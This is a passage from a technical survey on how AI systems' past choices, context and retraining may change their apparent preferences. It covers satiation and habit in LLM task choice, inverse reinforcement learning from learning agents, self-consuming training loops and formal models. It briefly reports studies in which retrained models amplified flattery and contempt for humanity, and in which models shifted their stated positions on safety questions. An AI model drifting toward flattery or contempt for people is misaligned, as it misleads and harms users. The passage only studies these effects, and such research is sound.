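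The main experiment shows how persistence can arise without any influence from past choices. Models chose which of six potions to brew and had to discover the recipes by trial and error, with all their earlier attempts in the prompt. People chose the same potion as on the previous trial 54% of the time, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did so 93% or 94% of the time.

GPT-5 brewed its chosen potion correctly in 87% of trials, so it may have repeated a goal because it knew the recipe. Claude succeeded in only 7%. In all fifty of its runs, Claude chose the first potion on the list more often than any other, and a fixed tendency to pick the first option would produce the same repetition. That tendency cannot explain the results of the fishing game, where the order of the offers changed every round.

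Molinaro and colleagues also limited how much of the record the models could see. The models' goals hardly changed even when they saw only the last twelve trials. Either the models' earlier choices had little effect on their goals, or the last twelve were enough to produce the same effect.

When agents aren't given a list of goals, repeated runs can help separate a lasting tendency from one that builds up within a session. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each agent ran for ten cycles, and what it wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all three of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about its own nature in all three. Grok 4 took a different approach in each run.

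A lasting preference would produce the same behaviour after every restart, as happened with GPT-5. If an agent keeps returning to its first idea because of its notes, different runs can settle on different activities, as happened with Grok 4. Three runs per model are too few to tell which explanation is right. Szeider also set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to 0.2 or lower, which makes similar runs more likely than at a normal setting.

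### What the model read

As a session runs, the context also fills with text the model did not write. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after various activities. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Both sides' arguments stay in the context during a debate, so this result does not show whether GPT-5 responded to its own words or its opponent's.

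In another condition, the models only read texts. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts, and the models' answers generally moved towards the slant of the text. Their actions changed too, with Grok 4 making a different choice in 23.3% of cases where it had to choose between tools or actions that implied a political position. Masking the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the changes in stated beliefs, so Geng and colleagues attribute these changes to the broader framing of the texts.

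The same could happen in the four rooms. A model that has chosen six letters about consciousness has also read them and written six replies. If it then moves to the coding room, the cause could be the number of letters it chose or something it read in them. An observer who attributed every such change to the model's choices would infer history-dependent utility whenever reading the letters had an effect.

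### Testing the four-room logs for satiation

Tagliabue and Dung published the logs of all 90 sessions, so an analyst could look for satiation without running a new experiment. The 30 free sessions are the best starting point, since they involve no payments. They contain 383 letters, and excluding the first letter in each session leaves 353 choices of a next letter. In the other 60 sessions, payments began only after the fourth letter, so the second to fourth letters would add 180 more choices.

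The analyst would first reduce each log to the sequence of letters read, with their themes and times. The analyst would record waiting, diary entries and statements that no letters remained separately. Otherwise, if a model stopped because it thought it had finished, the analysis would count it as having tired of reading.

A simple test for satiation is to check whether the model becomes more likely to leave the interests room as it reads more letters during a visit. If its taste is fixed, the chance that it leaves after each letter should stay the same. Tagliabue and Dung shuffled the letters, so the third letter of a visit should be no duller on average than the first.

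Lasting differences between sessions could hide satiation but would not produce a false positive, because they make the average chance of leaving fall as visits go on. Suppose that the model has a 50% chance of leaving after each letter in half the visits, and a 10% chance in the other half. Then 30% of visits end after the first letter. The visits that continue are mostly those with the 10% chance, so 24% of those remaining end after the second letter, and 19% of those still remaining end after the third.

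A plan to read two letters in each room would also make the chance of leaving rise. To distinguish the two, the analyst needs to look at whether interest recovers while the model is elsewhere. A logit model of the next letter could use

value of theme j = lasting taste for j + bonus if already in room j + bonus if j is still unread − λ × stock of j

The bonus for the current room accounts for the extra steps that moving takes, and the bonus for an unread theme accounts for a wish to sample everything once. The stock follows the same rule as in the rebounding bandit. The analyst would compare a stock that decays with one that never does, which is a count of the letters read. If the decaying stock predicted held-out sessions better, this would be evidence for satiation over a quota. The analyst could also recalculate the stock from only the last 100 actions to test whether the model's choices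 depended on the record it could still see.

The data could reveal only a large effect. Sonnet 4 read 98 letters about its interests in the free sessions, more than either of the other models. If half of these followed little recent reading on the theme and half followed a lot, a rise in the chance of leaving from 20% to 50% would be more than three standard errors, but a rise from 20% to 30% would be only slightly more than one standard error. Choices within a session may also be linked in ways the statistical model omits, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

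Even a clear result would not separate the effect of choosing from the effect of reading, because the models chose every letter they read. Separating the two would require new sessions in which some copies of a model receive the letters that another copy chose, in the same order.

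## Agents that are still learning, and models trained on their own outputs

An agent that is still learning can change its choices while its utility stays the same. Suppose option A always pays 0.6 and option B always pays 0.5. At first the agent knows nothing about the payoffs and picks A half the time. After enough practice it picks A 95% of the time. A stationary logit fit gives a utility gap of 0 for the early choices and 2.9 for the late ones, so an observer could easily mistake the learning for habit formation.

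The late estimate is defensible, because a payoff difference of 0.1 can appear as a logit gap of 2.9 if the agent's choices have little noise. But the early estimate is wrong on any scale, because the agent valued a payoff of 0.6 more than one of 0.5 all along.

### What a learner's choices reveal

One solution is to observe the agent for longer. If the agent picks the better option in 50% of its first hundred choices and 95% of the rest, a fit to the whole record gives a payoff gap of about 0.97 after 200 choices, 2.25 after 1,000 and 2.85 after 10,000. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the agent follows the logit rule with a fixed, known amount of noise and its estimates of the payoffs approach the truth fast enough.

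Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can recover the payoffs of every "no-regret" learner. Many learning algorithms are no-regret, which means that their average loss per step, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. An agent that always picks option A meets this standard whether option B's payoff is equal to A's or much lower, and the proof uses an example of this kind. An observer can identify an option that is at least as good as the others, but can't tell how much better it is, if at all.

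### Using the change itself

An observer who sees the agent improve can also use the improvement as evidence. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the agent updates its policy, meaning its choice probabilities in every state, by the rule

new probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the old policy. It includes a bonus, scaled by α, for keeping later choices varied.

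The observer works backwards. Multiplying the logarithm of the new probabilities by α gives the action values, up to a constant in each state. Each action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows under the old policy. The observer has seen the old policy too, so it can separate the two parts:

reward(s, a) = α ln π_new(a | s) + αγ × [average over next states of KL(π_old, π_new)]

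where π stands for a policy, γ is the discount factor and KL is a standard measure of how much two policies differ. The result matches the true reward up to a shaping term, the usual ambiguity in IRL.

In the two-payoff example, the KL term is the same for both options and cancels. If α is 0.034, a single update raises the agent's probability of choosing the higher payoff from 50% to 95%. The observer multiplies α by the log-odds of 95%, which is 2.94, and recovers the payoff difference of 0.1. The old policy adds nothing to this calculation, but it matters in a maze, where the value of a step depends on what the agent would do next.

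Jacq and colleagues tested the formula in a small grid world, using an agent that began by moving at random. The agent's score rose from −19.7 to 0.72 after one update. A new agent trained on the reward inferred from these two policies scored 5.68, the highest possible. The observer therefore learned enough to act optimally by watching an agent that was still performing poorly.

For this result, the observer was given both exact policies, the map, the discount factor and α. In a harder test, it was given only 1,000 moves from each policy and used an α of 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. When the learner used the update rule that the observer's method assumes, it scored 4.18, and an agent trained on the inferred reward scored 4.68. When the learner used Q-learning instead, it scored 3.99 and the agent scored 3.65, a difference well within the variation between runs.

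The method also worked on three of four simulated robots, where agents trained on the inferred rewards improved on the learner's first observed score by 40–54% more than the learner itself did. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, the trained agent did worse than the learner had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the hopper fell over so often early on that the method treated lying on the ground as rewarding. An observer of any learner could similarly mistake a common failure for a goal.

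### Agents that learn by gradient steps

Other agents learn by adjusting their parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises expected reward. For the two payoffs, let θ be the agent's only parameter, with P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−θ)]. The expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.1 × P(A), so on average each step changes θ by

learning rate × 0.1 × P(A) × [1 − P(A)]

The table follows this agent with a learning rate of 1. The stationary gap equals θ.

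| Steps so far | P(A) | Stationary gap | Next change in θ | Change divided by P(A)[1 − P(A)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0 | 0.0250 | 0.1 |
| 43 | 73% | 1.0 | 0.0197 | 0.1 |
| 112 | 88% | 2.0 | 0.0105 | 0.1 |
| 248 | 95% | 2.9 | 0.0048 | 0.1 |

The stationary gap keeps growing, while the last column gives the true payoff difference at every stage. But the observer needs to know the learning rate. Someone who assumed a rate of 2 would infer a difference of 0.05. Developers often lower the learning rate during training, and an observer who didn't know this would think the agent was losing interest in A.

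*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) applies this idea both to a sequence of policies and to recorded behaviour alone. Its theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead represents the reward with a neural network. Its observer sees only states and actions. The paper assumes that the agent uses REINFORCE, a basic gradient method, with a small, known learning rate.

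The agent's policy hardly changes over a few episodes because the learning rate is small, so Sivakumar and colleagues group the episodes into bundles of fifteen and train a neural network to imitate each bundle. The differences between successive imitations approximate the agent's updates, and they use a second network to find rewards that would explain those updates. Larger bundles provide more data for each imitation but mix episodes from policies that differ more.

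The test used a seven-by-seven grid with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. After 5,000 episodes, the inferred rewards correctly identified the goal and the squares on the best path. A new agent trained on them earned an average of 57.8, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true rewards. The first 750 episodes were enough to infer the rough pattern of the rewards. Estimates varied most for squares the agent rarely visited.

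In the main test, the imitating network had the same structure as the agent's network. Some other structures worked equally well, but one with twice as many hidden units cut the new agent's average to 46.9. Sivakumar and colleagues also rescaled the inferred rewards before comparing them with the true ones, so the comparison does not test whether the method recovers the absolute size of the rewards.

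These methods fit one reward to every update, so they assume utility is fixed. If the payoff difference doubled halfway through training, the last column of the table would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. But doubling the learning rate would have the same effect, so the rise points to a change in reward only if the observer knows how the agent learns.

### Training on selected outputs

A generative model's outputs can affect its later behaviour by becoming training data. The image generator Midjourney, for example, shows users four pictures and lets them pick one to enlarge. The data set JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on them.

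Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when this process repeats. A curator picks among the model's outputs by the logit rule, and the next model learns to reproduce the selected outputs. If the curator chooses from a very large number of candidates each time, then

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(r(x))

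where r(x) is the curator's reward for output x. After t rounds, the original probability has been multiplied by exp(t × r(x)), apart from a constant. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model's outputs converge on those with the highest reward available at the start.

If the curator's rewards for two initially equally common outputs are 0.6 and 0.5, the model's log-odds in favour of the first rise by 0.1 per round. The first output's share reaches 95% after about 30 rounds, or about 39 if the curator sees only four candidates at a time. The model's output shares start and end at the same values as the learning agent's choice shares, although no one's reward has changed.

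Whether the model's own utility has changed depends on whose reward this is. For the learning agent, 0.6 and 0.5 are its own payoffs, and it is getting better at obtaining them. In the retraining loop, they are the curator's payoffs, and the model has no reward except what the curator's selections impose. If utility means only what a system's choices favour, the model's utility gap has grown from 0 to 2.9.

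Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the model eventually produced almost nothing else. In another test, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its label, whatever the label was. Some classes still became more common and others rarer, presumably because the common classes were easier for the classifier to recognise. When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the proportions of the classes stayed roughly equal.

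### When the curator changes too

People who see a model's outputs every day may come to like what it produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this effect to the loop by moving the curator's preferences slightly towards the model's average output after each round. They prove that, without outside data, any sufficiently distinct output can come to dominate if the model and the curator both start close enough to it. With enough outside data in every round, the system always reaches the same state, wherever it starts.

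In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a simulated curator who initially favoured aeroplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in twenty rounds. One who favoured cats had the same effect on cats. When 90% of each training set was real images, all ten classes stayed near their original shares whichever class the curator favoured.

The experiment is weak evidence that changing preferences cause lock-in. In each round, the curator's preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output, so after twenty rounds the starting preference still had a weight of 82%. A fixed preference would probably have produced much the same result, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues. The preferences also followed an equation that the researchers wrote, so the experiment couldn't test whether people's tastes change this way.

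These image experiments count how many pictures fall into each class. The model never chooses between classes, so none of them measures its preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) likewise tracks class proportions when some curators are malicious. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) retrains the small language model GPT-2 under two curators' conflicting preferences for output length. The range of lengths stays wide, and is wider when the two targets are further apart. This shows that the outputs stay diverse, but not whether the model has a preference about length. It might write both short and long texts because it has no such preference or because it has learned to serve both curators.

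### Retraining language models

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on language models. The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, flattery and contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained a new model on the previous model's outputs. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

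Traits usually persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents for their successors, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. In the question-and-answer setting, one model became more superstitious when the trait came from 24 initial examples and each successor trained on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 initial examples, the trait almost disappeared by the sixth round. Larger training sets kept traits roughly constant, in some cases for twenty rounds.

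This is expected when nobody selects the outputs. If a model mentions luck in 60% of its answers, a successor that copies it perfectly will do the same. With only 30 answers in the training set, chance alone will often move the share that mention luck at least 9 percentage points away from 60%, so small training sets may explain some of the erratic results.

Amplification was common under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, which lacked the trait, so every round rewarded the trait again. The effect accumulated when each round continued from the latest weights, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original weights.

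Restarting each generation from the same base model helps show where the history is stored. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) also does this, so earlier outputs can influence later ones only through the training data. Roe and colleagues' comparison suggests that amplification under DPO mostly requires changes that build up in the weights.

But their scores measure how answers sound, which may differ from what a model would choose. A model that talks constantly about luck might still pick a guaranteed payment over a lottery ticket. Strong traits also tended to make the answers less coherent, and one model eventually produced almost nothing but lucky emojis. To measure preferences, researchers would have to offer every generation of the model the same choices in fresh sessions.

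*Value Drifts* (2025) comes closer to measuring values by tracking the positions models take on several topics during training. Supervised training set these positions, and later preference optimisation hardly changed them. But the preference data came from two public collections, so these results do not show what happens when models train on their own outputs.

### A persona that keeps doing the same things

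Repetitive behaviour can also appear without retraining. In *AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026), eight language models each wrote forty days in the life of the same fictional character, with five events a day. Summaries of earlier days fed into later ones. The 200 events in each run fell into ten or eleven categories of action. On average, 95–98% of the events in a five-day period belonged to a category that had appeared before that period.

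That percentage is weak evidence about habits, because a program that picked at random from eleven equally likely categories would score about 95% on the same measure. The program would pass 90% on day 10, and all eight models passed 90% between days 7 and 11. The number of categories also depends on how broadly the researcher defines them.

Li also grouped the events into narrower themes. Each model produced 24 to 42 themes, and only two to eight new ones in the last ten days. This is better evidence that the stories became repetitive, but it doesn't show that earlier events caused the repetition. Even without a record of earlier days, the models might have given a character with the same background and interests the same few activities.

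A control without the record would help to settle this. Li reports that a standalone generator "with no runtime feedback" also repeated themes in 88% of events, which would suggest that repetition doesn't require the record. But the generator's figures are identical to GPT's in the main test, down to the number of new themes in each ten-day period, so both sets may come from the same run. In the full system, one change reduced repetition from 61.8% to 39.4%. Li keeps the change secret for commercial reasons, so readers can't tell whether it worked by weakening the influence of past outputs.

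Even a clear effect of the record would need careful interpretation, because the actions belong to a character. A model that makes a student character study every day may just be keeping the story consistent and have no preference for studying.

### Telling learning from changing utility

If the experimenter can control what the agent observes, hiding the payoffs is a simple way to test whether the agent learns only from them or whether its own choices also change its preferences. Suppose the two-payoff agent has reached a 73% probability of choosing A and continues to choose without seeing or receiving any payoffs. If it learns only from payoffs, that probability will stop changing. If each choice of A makes A more attractive, it will keep rising.

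With a language model, the experimenter can also tell the model the payoffs. If it then chooses a certain 0.6 over a certain 0.5 from the beginning, its early indifference between A and B came from ignorance. This doesn't work for an agent such as the gradient learner, which cannot use a description of the payoffs.

The observer can also swap the payoffs so that B becomes the better option. A learner would eventually switch to B, while an agent whose habit was worth more than the payoff difference never would. But the switch can be slow. If the gradient learner in the table was choosing A 95% of the time before the swap, it would need about 248 steps to return to an even split, and about as many again to choose B 95% of the time. An observer who stopped after a hundred steps would see an agent that still preferred A and could mistake slow learning for habit.

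An experimenter can save a copy of a retrained model after each round and give every copy the same questions in fresh sessions. In some questions the model would choose between fully described outcomes, and in others it would predict what each option leads to. If the choices change from one copy to the next but the predictions do not, new information is an unlikely explanation. If utility gaps of 1 and 2 become 2 and 4, the model's choices may only have become less noisy, but less noise cannot explain a reversal in the order of the options.

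## What a history-dependent preference model must contain

The table compares cases in which past choices affected, or seemed to affect, later ones. A negative effect means that choosing an option makes the agent less likely to choose it again. The last column gives the main explanation that does not require a change in utility.

| Case | What carries the history | Sign | How fast it fades | What resets it | Rival explanation |
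|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebounding bandit | a stock for each option | negative | by a fixed share per step | a restart or a long rest | a fresh draw from several rankings at each choice |
| Agents with internal needs | need variables | negative | as fast as the needs grow back | setting the variables by hand | a learning algorithm that settled on poor behaviour |
| Agents with novelty bonuses | visit counts | negative | never | clearing the counts | a lasting preference for the other place |
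| Thirsty mice | the mouse's thirst | negative after drinking | unknown | time without water | knowledge that the port stays empty for up to 90 seconds |
| Households | the household's habits | positive, if any | unclear, perhaps months for tobacco | nothing the analyst controls | lasting differences in taste |
| Language models shown their answers | context window | negative for letters, positive for facts | unknown | a fresh session | instructions, evidence or similar questions |
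| Language models choosing tasks | context window and notes | unclear | unknown | a fresh session without notes | a plan to sample everything, or what the model read |
| Learners and retrained models | weights | positive | only with further training | loading an earlier copy | better knowledge of the payoffs, or a curator's reward |

Earlier choices in a context window can strengthen or weaken a preference, so an analyst can't infer the direction of the effect from knowing that it comes through the context window. A general model has to allow for either direction and for different rates of decay.

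### The parts of the model

For an agent that looks no further than its next choice, one formula covers these cases:

value of option j now = m_j + [sum of w_jk × s_k over all options k] + i_j

Here m_j is the base value of what the agent expects to get from j, s_k is the stock of option k, and i_j is the effect of instructions. Each unit of k's stock adds the weight w_jk to the value of j. If j and k are the same option, a negative weight produces satiation and a positive one produces habit formation. *Understanding Fashion Cycles as a Social Choice* (2010) uses the same form as the rebounding bandit, in which no option affects another, to explain why people rotate between restaurants or political parties.

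Weights between different options represent spillover, where choosing one option changes how much the agent values another. For example, a coding agent that has written many unit tests might also tire of integration tests, even if it has never written one. If the analyst leaves out the weight between the two, integration tests will seem to lose value for no reason.

Spillover also makes a running session harder to interpret. If all stocks decay at the same rate and the agent picks one option at every step, the stocks soon add up to a constant, which is 1 when half of each stock carries over. In the bandit example, the utility gap between A and B was 1.8 minus 3 times the stock of A. Once the stocks add up to 1, this equals −1.2 plus 3 times the stock of B. The agent may therefore like A more but tire of it, or it may like B more but find A more attractive after each choice of B. Both descriptions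 predict the same choices from then on. In a fresh session, where both stocks are zero, the first agent would pick A and the second would pick B.

The model also needs to specify the share ρ of each stock's value that remains after the agent restarts. For a language model that begins a fresh session without notes, ρ is 0, and for a change stored in the weights, it is 1. If the bandit agent restarts with A's stock still at 0.67, A is worth only 1 and the agent picks B. An observer who assumed a full reset would conclude that the agent prefers B when rested.

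The agent's beliefs affect m_j. Suppose a working search tool is worth 5 to an agent that thinks the tool works 80% of the time. After three failed searches, the agent lowers that estimate to 40%, so m_j falls from 4 to 2. In a model without beliefs, this drop would look like satiation, but a message that the tool is working again would restore m_j and rest would not.

The instruction term can also depend on the record. If a prompt asks for equal numbers of two tasks, i_j favours the one the agent has chosen less often. Deleting the request while keeping the record removes this term and leaves the stocks unchanged.

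### Why the model needs restrictions

Suppose instead that the observer lets reward depend on the agent's entire history in any way at all. One formula then fits every agent:

reward of a choice after a history = ln(probability of that choice after that history)

Exponentiating this reward gives back the probability, so a short-sighted agent with these rewards would follow the logit rule and reproduce the behaviour. The formula also fits an agent that plans ahead. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can choose the long-run values freely, and setting them all to zero gives this formula. Their agent also earns a bonus for varying its choices, which on average cancels the negative rewards. Every future then has a value of zero, so the agent has no reason to look ahead. They note that maximum entropy IRL, a standard method, is comparable to holding the long-run values constant, so many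 IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent.

The agent that chose A, A, B, A, B, A picked A again one time in three after an A, so the formula gives A a reward of −1.10 and B a reward of −0.41 in that state. The formula would fit just as well if the agent were tossing a coin, filling a quota or following an instruction to alternate, so a perfect fit is no evidence that past choices changed the agent's utility.

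An unrestricted fit also can't predict anything. The seventh choice follows a history of six choices that has never occurred, so the observer has no probability to put into the formula.

Limiting the memory to a few choices reduces the number of parameters, but that number still grows quickly as the memory gets longer. With four options, there are 64 possible sequences of the last three choices. The model needs three probabilities for each sequence, since the four must sum to 1, so it has 192 parameters in total.

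| Model for four options | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Fixed utilities | 3 |
| Stocks with one shared effect and one shared decay rate | 5 |
| Stocks with a separate effect and decay rate for each option | 11 |
| Memory of the last choice | 12 |
| Memory of the last two choices | 48 |
| Memory of the last three choices | 192 |

A record of 1,000 choices contains each of the 64 sequences about 16 times on average, so an estimated choice probability near one half has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Some sequences may never occur. An agent that quickly tires of an option might never choose it three times in a row, so the record would not show what the agent would do after such a run.

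In the five-number model, every choice can help estimate the same effect and decay rate, and the stocks can reflect choices made more than three steps ago. But the model's restrictions may be wrong, for instance if the agent recovers from one option faster than from another. An analyst can add a separate decay rate and keep it only if it improves predictions for new sessions.

### Adding the past to the state

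State augmentation adds a summary of the past to the agent's current state, which turns a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one. In the rebounding bandit, the stocks are this summary. The current stocks and the next choice determine the next stocks, so standard planning and IRL methods apply. When the disturbances are random, Liu and colleagues instead store two numbers for each option: how far satiation had lowered its reward when the agent last chose it, and how many steps have passed since then.

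The augmented state space can be very large. Rawat and Rust point out that dividing each of d continuous variables into N levels produces N^d states, so four stocks with ten levels each would turn every situation into 10,000 states. But if the model leaves out the stocks, the bandit agent that alternates between A and B seems to choose at random.

Sometimes a system's preferences depend on particular past events. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to patrol four areas of a grid in a fixed order. Whether it should head for the second area or the third depends on where it has already been. A reward machine keeps track of this by moving between a few memory states, called nodes. With four nodes, a grid of sixteen cells becomes an ordinary problem with 64 states, one for each combination of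 cell and node.

To infer the machine, Shehab and colleagues compare the robot's behaviour in the same cell after different sequences of events. If its action probabilities differ, the two sequences must have led to different nodes. They then search by computer for the smallest machine consistent with all such differences. They prove that this method finds the right machine, or one that produces the same behaviour, if the observer knows an upper limit on the number of nodes and sees behaviour after long enough sequences. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies a harder version, in which the observer doesn't know which events matter, and likewise describes the problem as having several solutions.

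The comparison identifies differences in memory, and treating them as differences in reward is an assumption. A robot that avoids a corridor after finding its door locked would also behave differently in the same cell. An observer using this method would mistake the robot's knowledge of the locked door for part of what it values.

Augmenting the state with history also leaves more rewards undetermined. Four options and 64 remembered histories make 256 rewards, but a planner's behaviour provides only 192 independent numbers. This leaves one undetermined number for each history, so we can't tell from the agent's choices whether it likes or dislikes being satiated. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for sessions of fixed length, reward changes leave behaviour the same only if they amount to shaping terms.

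For another kind of agent, the past affects choices only through the total reward earned so far. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) studies agents that maximise the average of U(total reward), where U is a curve representing their attitude to risk. Suppose U is the square root, and an agent can take 50 euros for certain or a 40% chance of 150 euros. If it has earned nothing so far, it takes the certain 50, because that gives a U of 7.1 and the gamble gives an average of 4.9. If it has already earned 1,000 euros, it gambles, because the gamble gives an average of 32.5 and the certain payment gives 32.4.

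Lazzati and Metelli add the reward collected so far to the state. Their algorithms take the reward function as given and infer a utility function, U, from the agent's choices. Many utility functions fit the agent's behaviour in one environment, and observing it in several environments narrows them down.

The method infers risk attitude and would not detect satiation. When nothing depends on chance, every increasing U ranks the totals in the same order, so its shape has no effect on behaviour. An experimenter can therefore distinguish risk attitude from satiation by making every payment certain. If the agent's past choices still affect its later ones, its attitude to risk is not the cause.

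### Axioms for history

Axioms make it easier to see which choices would contradict a model. *History-dependent Preferences* (Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer, 2026) begins with comparisons such as tea after one history against coffee after another. Three of its axioms limit how history can matter. Repeating a whole history makes no difference, so AB has the same effect as ABAB. The order of past choices makes no difference, and the value of A does not depend on which other options the agent chose instead of A. Together, these axioms mean that A's value depends only on A's share of past choices.

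With further axioms, Dolgopolov and colleagues derive the formula

value of A = (1 − A's share of past choices) × u(A)

One of these axioms, a taste for variety, requires that choosing A again never makes A more attractive. Another, consistency, applies to two histories of the same length. If A after the first history is better than B after the second, A must still be better when the agent adds an A to the first and a B to the second. The formula meets this condition because, after n choices, choosing any option once more multiplies its value by the same factor, n/(n + 1).

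An agent with limited memory must violate at least one of the three axioms about history if its past choices have any effect. Suppose only the last 100 choices matter, as for a language model that sees only its last 100 actions. Take any history that contains both A and B, and repeat it a hundred times. Reordering the result can put a hundred As or a hundred Bs at the end, and under the axioms both versions have the same effect as the original. A hundred As must therefore have the same effect as a hundred Bs.

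Puig derives history-discounted utility, the model with separate rates for use and rest, from axioms about the payment the agent would accept to give up an option. Under these axioms, using the option never raises this payment, and rest never lowers it or raises it above its original level. Two further conditions make both rates constant.

An experimenter can also measure how strongly the agent discounts the future, separately from satiation and recovery, by offering payments at different dates. In the basic model, no option ever becomes worse than nothing, but Puig also develops a version in which too much chocolate is worse than none.

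### Same tastes, different foresight

In the rebounding bandit, a planner could choose differently from a short-sighted agent with the same utilities, and in other models the difference can be much larger. *A Taste for Variety* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer, 2024) gives an example in which option A has a base value of 1 and option B has a base value of 10. Each option loses up to 90% of its value in proportion to its share of past choices. A short-sighted agent always picks B, even as B's value falls towards 1. The best long-run plan picks A about 45% of the time and earns an average of about 3 per step.

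A stationary logit model fitted to the planner's choices would give a gap of only 0.18 in favour of B, although the short-sighted agent always picks B.

In one of Puig's examples, a planner chooses nothing when it could have something it likes. Three options have base values of 5, 4 and 3. Each use multiplies an option's value by 0.42, and each step of rest divides it by 0.75 until it returns to its base value. The discount factor is 0.95. Over nine steps, the best plan is to take the three options in order, then nothing, then the three again, then the second and the first. At the fourth step, the first option is worth 3.7, but waiting lets all three recover further. The plan earns a discounted total of 25.7, compared with 23.6 for a short-sighted agent, which always takes an option. An observer who assumed short-sighted choice would conclude that the planner disliked all three options at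 the fourth step.

Telling the agent which choice is its last removes this problem. The agent then has no reason to save an option for later, so its last choice reflects its current values. Repeating this after different histories would show how those values change, even if the observer doesn't know how far ahead the agent usually plans.

Foresight also includes whether an agent predicts its own later choices. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe an agent that gives rewards a weight of 1 now, 1/2 one step later and 1/3 two steps later. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. Before joining, the agent values the plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, but after joining, it values exercising at −16 + 15 =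 −1.

An agent that sticks to its original plan joins the gym and exercises. An agent that plans afresh at each step, without expecting to change its mind, joins and then goes home. If it expects to change its mind, it never joins. In the second case, buying the membership might seem to have made the agent value exercise less, although its rewards stayed the same and only their timing changed.

### Experiments on AI systems

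An ordinary log shows only one choice after each full history. Researchers can estimate the probability of each choice after a given history by restarting a language model many times from the same saved transcript. They can then change one detail in the transcript and repeat the process to see how that detail affects the probabilities.

With forced histories, the experimenter can also write the record of past choices. The table gives A's value after three such records under three models, each with a base value of 3. In the stock model, half the stock carries over and each unit lowers A's value by 3. In the share model, A's value falls in proportion to its share of past choices. In the count model, each past choice of A permanently lowers its value by 0.5.

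| Forced history | Decaying stock | Share of choices | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAABBB | 2.67 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| BBBAAA | 0.38 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| BBBAAABBBAAA | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

Comparing the first two records shows whether order matters, and comparing the last two shows whether the total number of past choices matters when A's share stays the same. A system choosing freely might never produce these records, and it certainly wouldn't produce them equally often.

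Changing who an answer is attributed to tests whether the model responds to its own past or just to the text. In their version of this test, Kumaran and colleagues also changed what the prompt said about accuracy. A cleaner test would attribute the answer to another copy of the same model and change nothing else. The copy has the same knowledge, so its answer is equally good evidence. If the model still held more firmly to its own answer, better information could not be the reason.

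Enforced rest means making the agent do something else before it chooses again. A pause doesn't change a language model with fixed weights, so the rest has to consist of text. If half of the satiation carries over at each step, two unrelated tasks should restore three quarters of the lost value, but they should restore none if satiation depends only on a count of past choices. The earlier choices should stay visible to the agent, so that losing the record of them isn't mistaken for recovery. Varying the length of the unrelated tasks would show whether satiation fades with the number of tasks or the amount of text.

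### A two-by-two design

An experiment can separate the effect of a record from lasting preferences by varying both whether the first choice is free or randomly assigned and whether the model can see that choice when it chooses again. Suppose a model chooses twice between tasks A and B for each of many pairs of tasks. It has a lasting preference for A in half the pairs and for B in the other half, and it picks the preferred task 80% of the time. Seeing an earlier choice adds 0.5 to the utility of repeating it. The table shows how often the second choice would match the first.

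| First choice | Record hidden | Record shown |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 68% | 75% |
| Assigned | 50% | 58% |

When the model chooses freely and the record is hidden, the 68% comes entirely from lasting preferences. When the experimenter assigns the choice and hides the record, the result should be 50%. Any other figure would mean that the assignment was not random or that some trace of it had reached the model. When the experimenter assigns the choice and shows the record, the 8 points above 50% are the effect of the record. With about 350 sessions, this result would be three standard errors above 50%.

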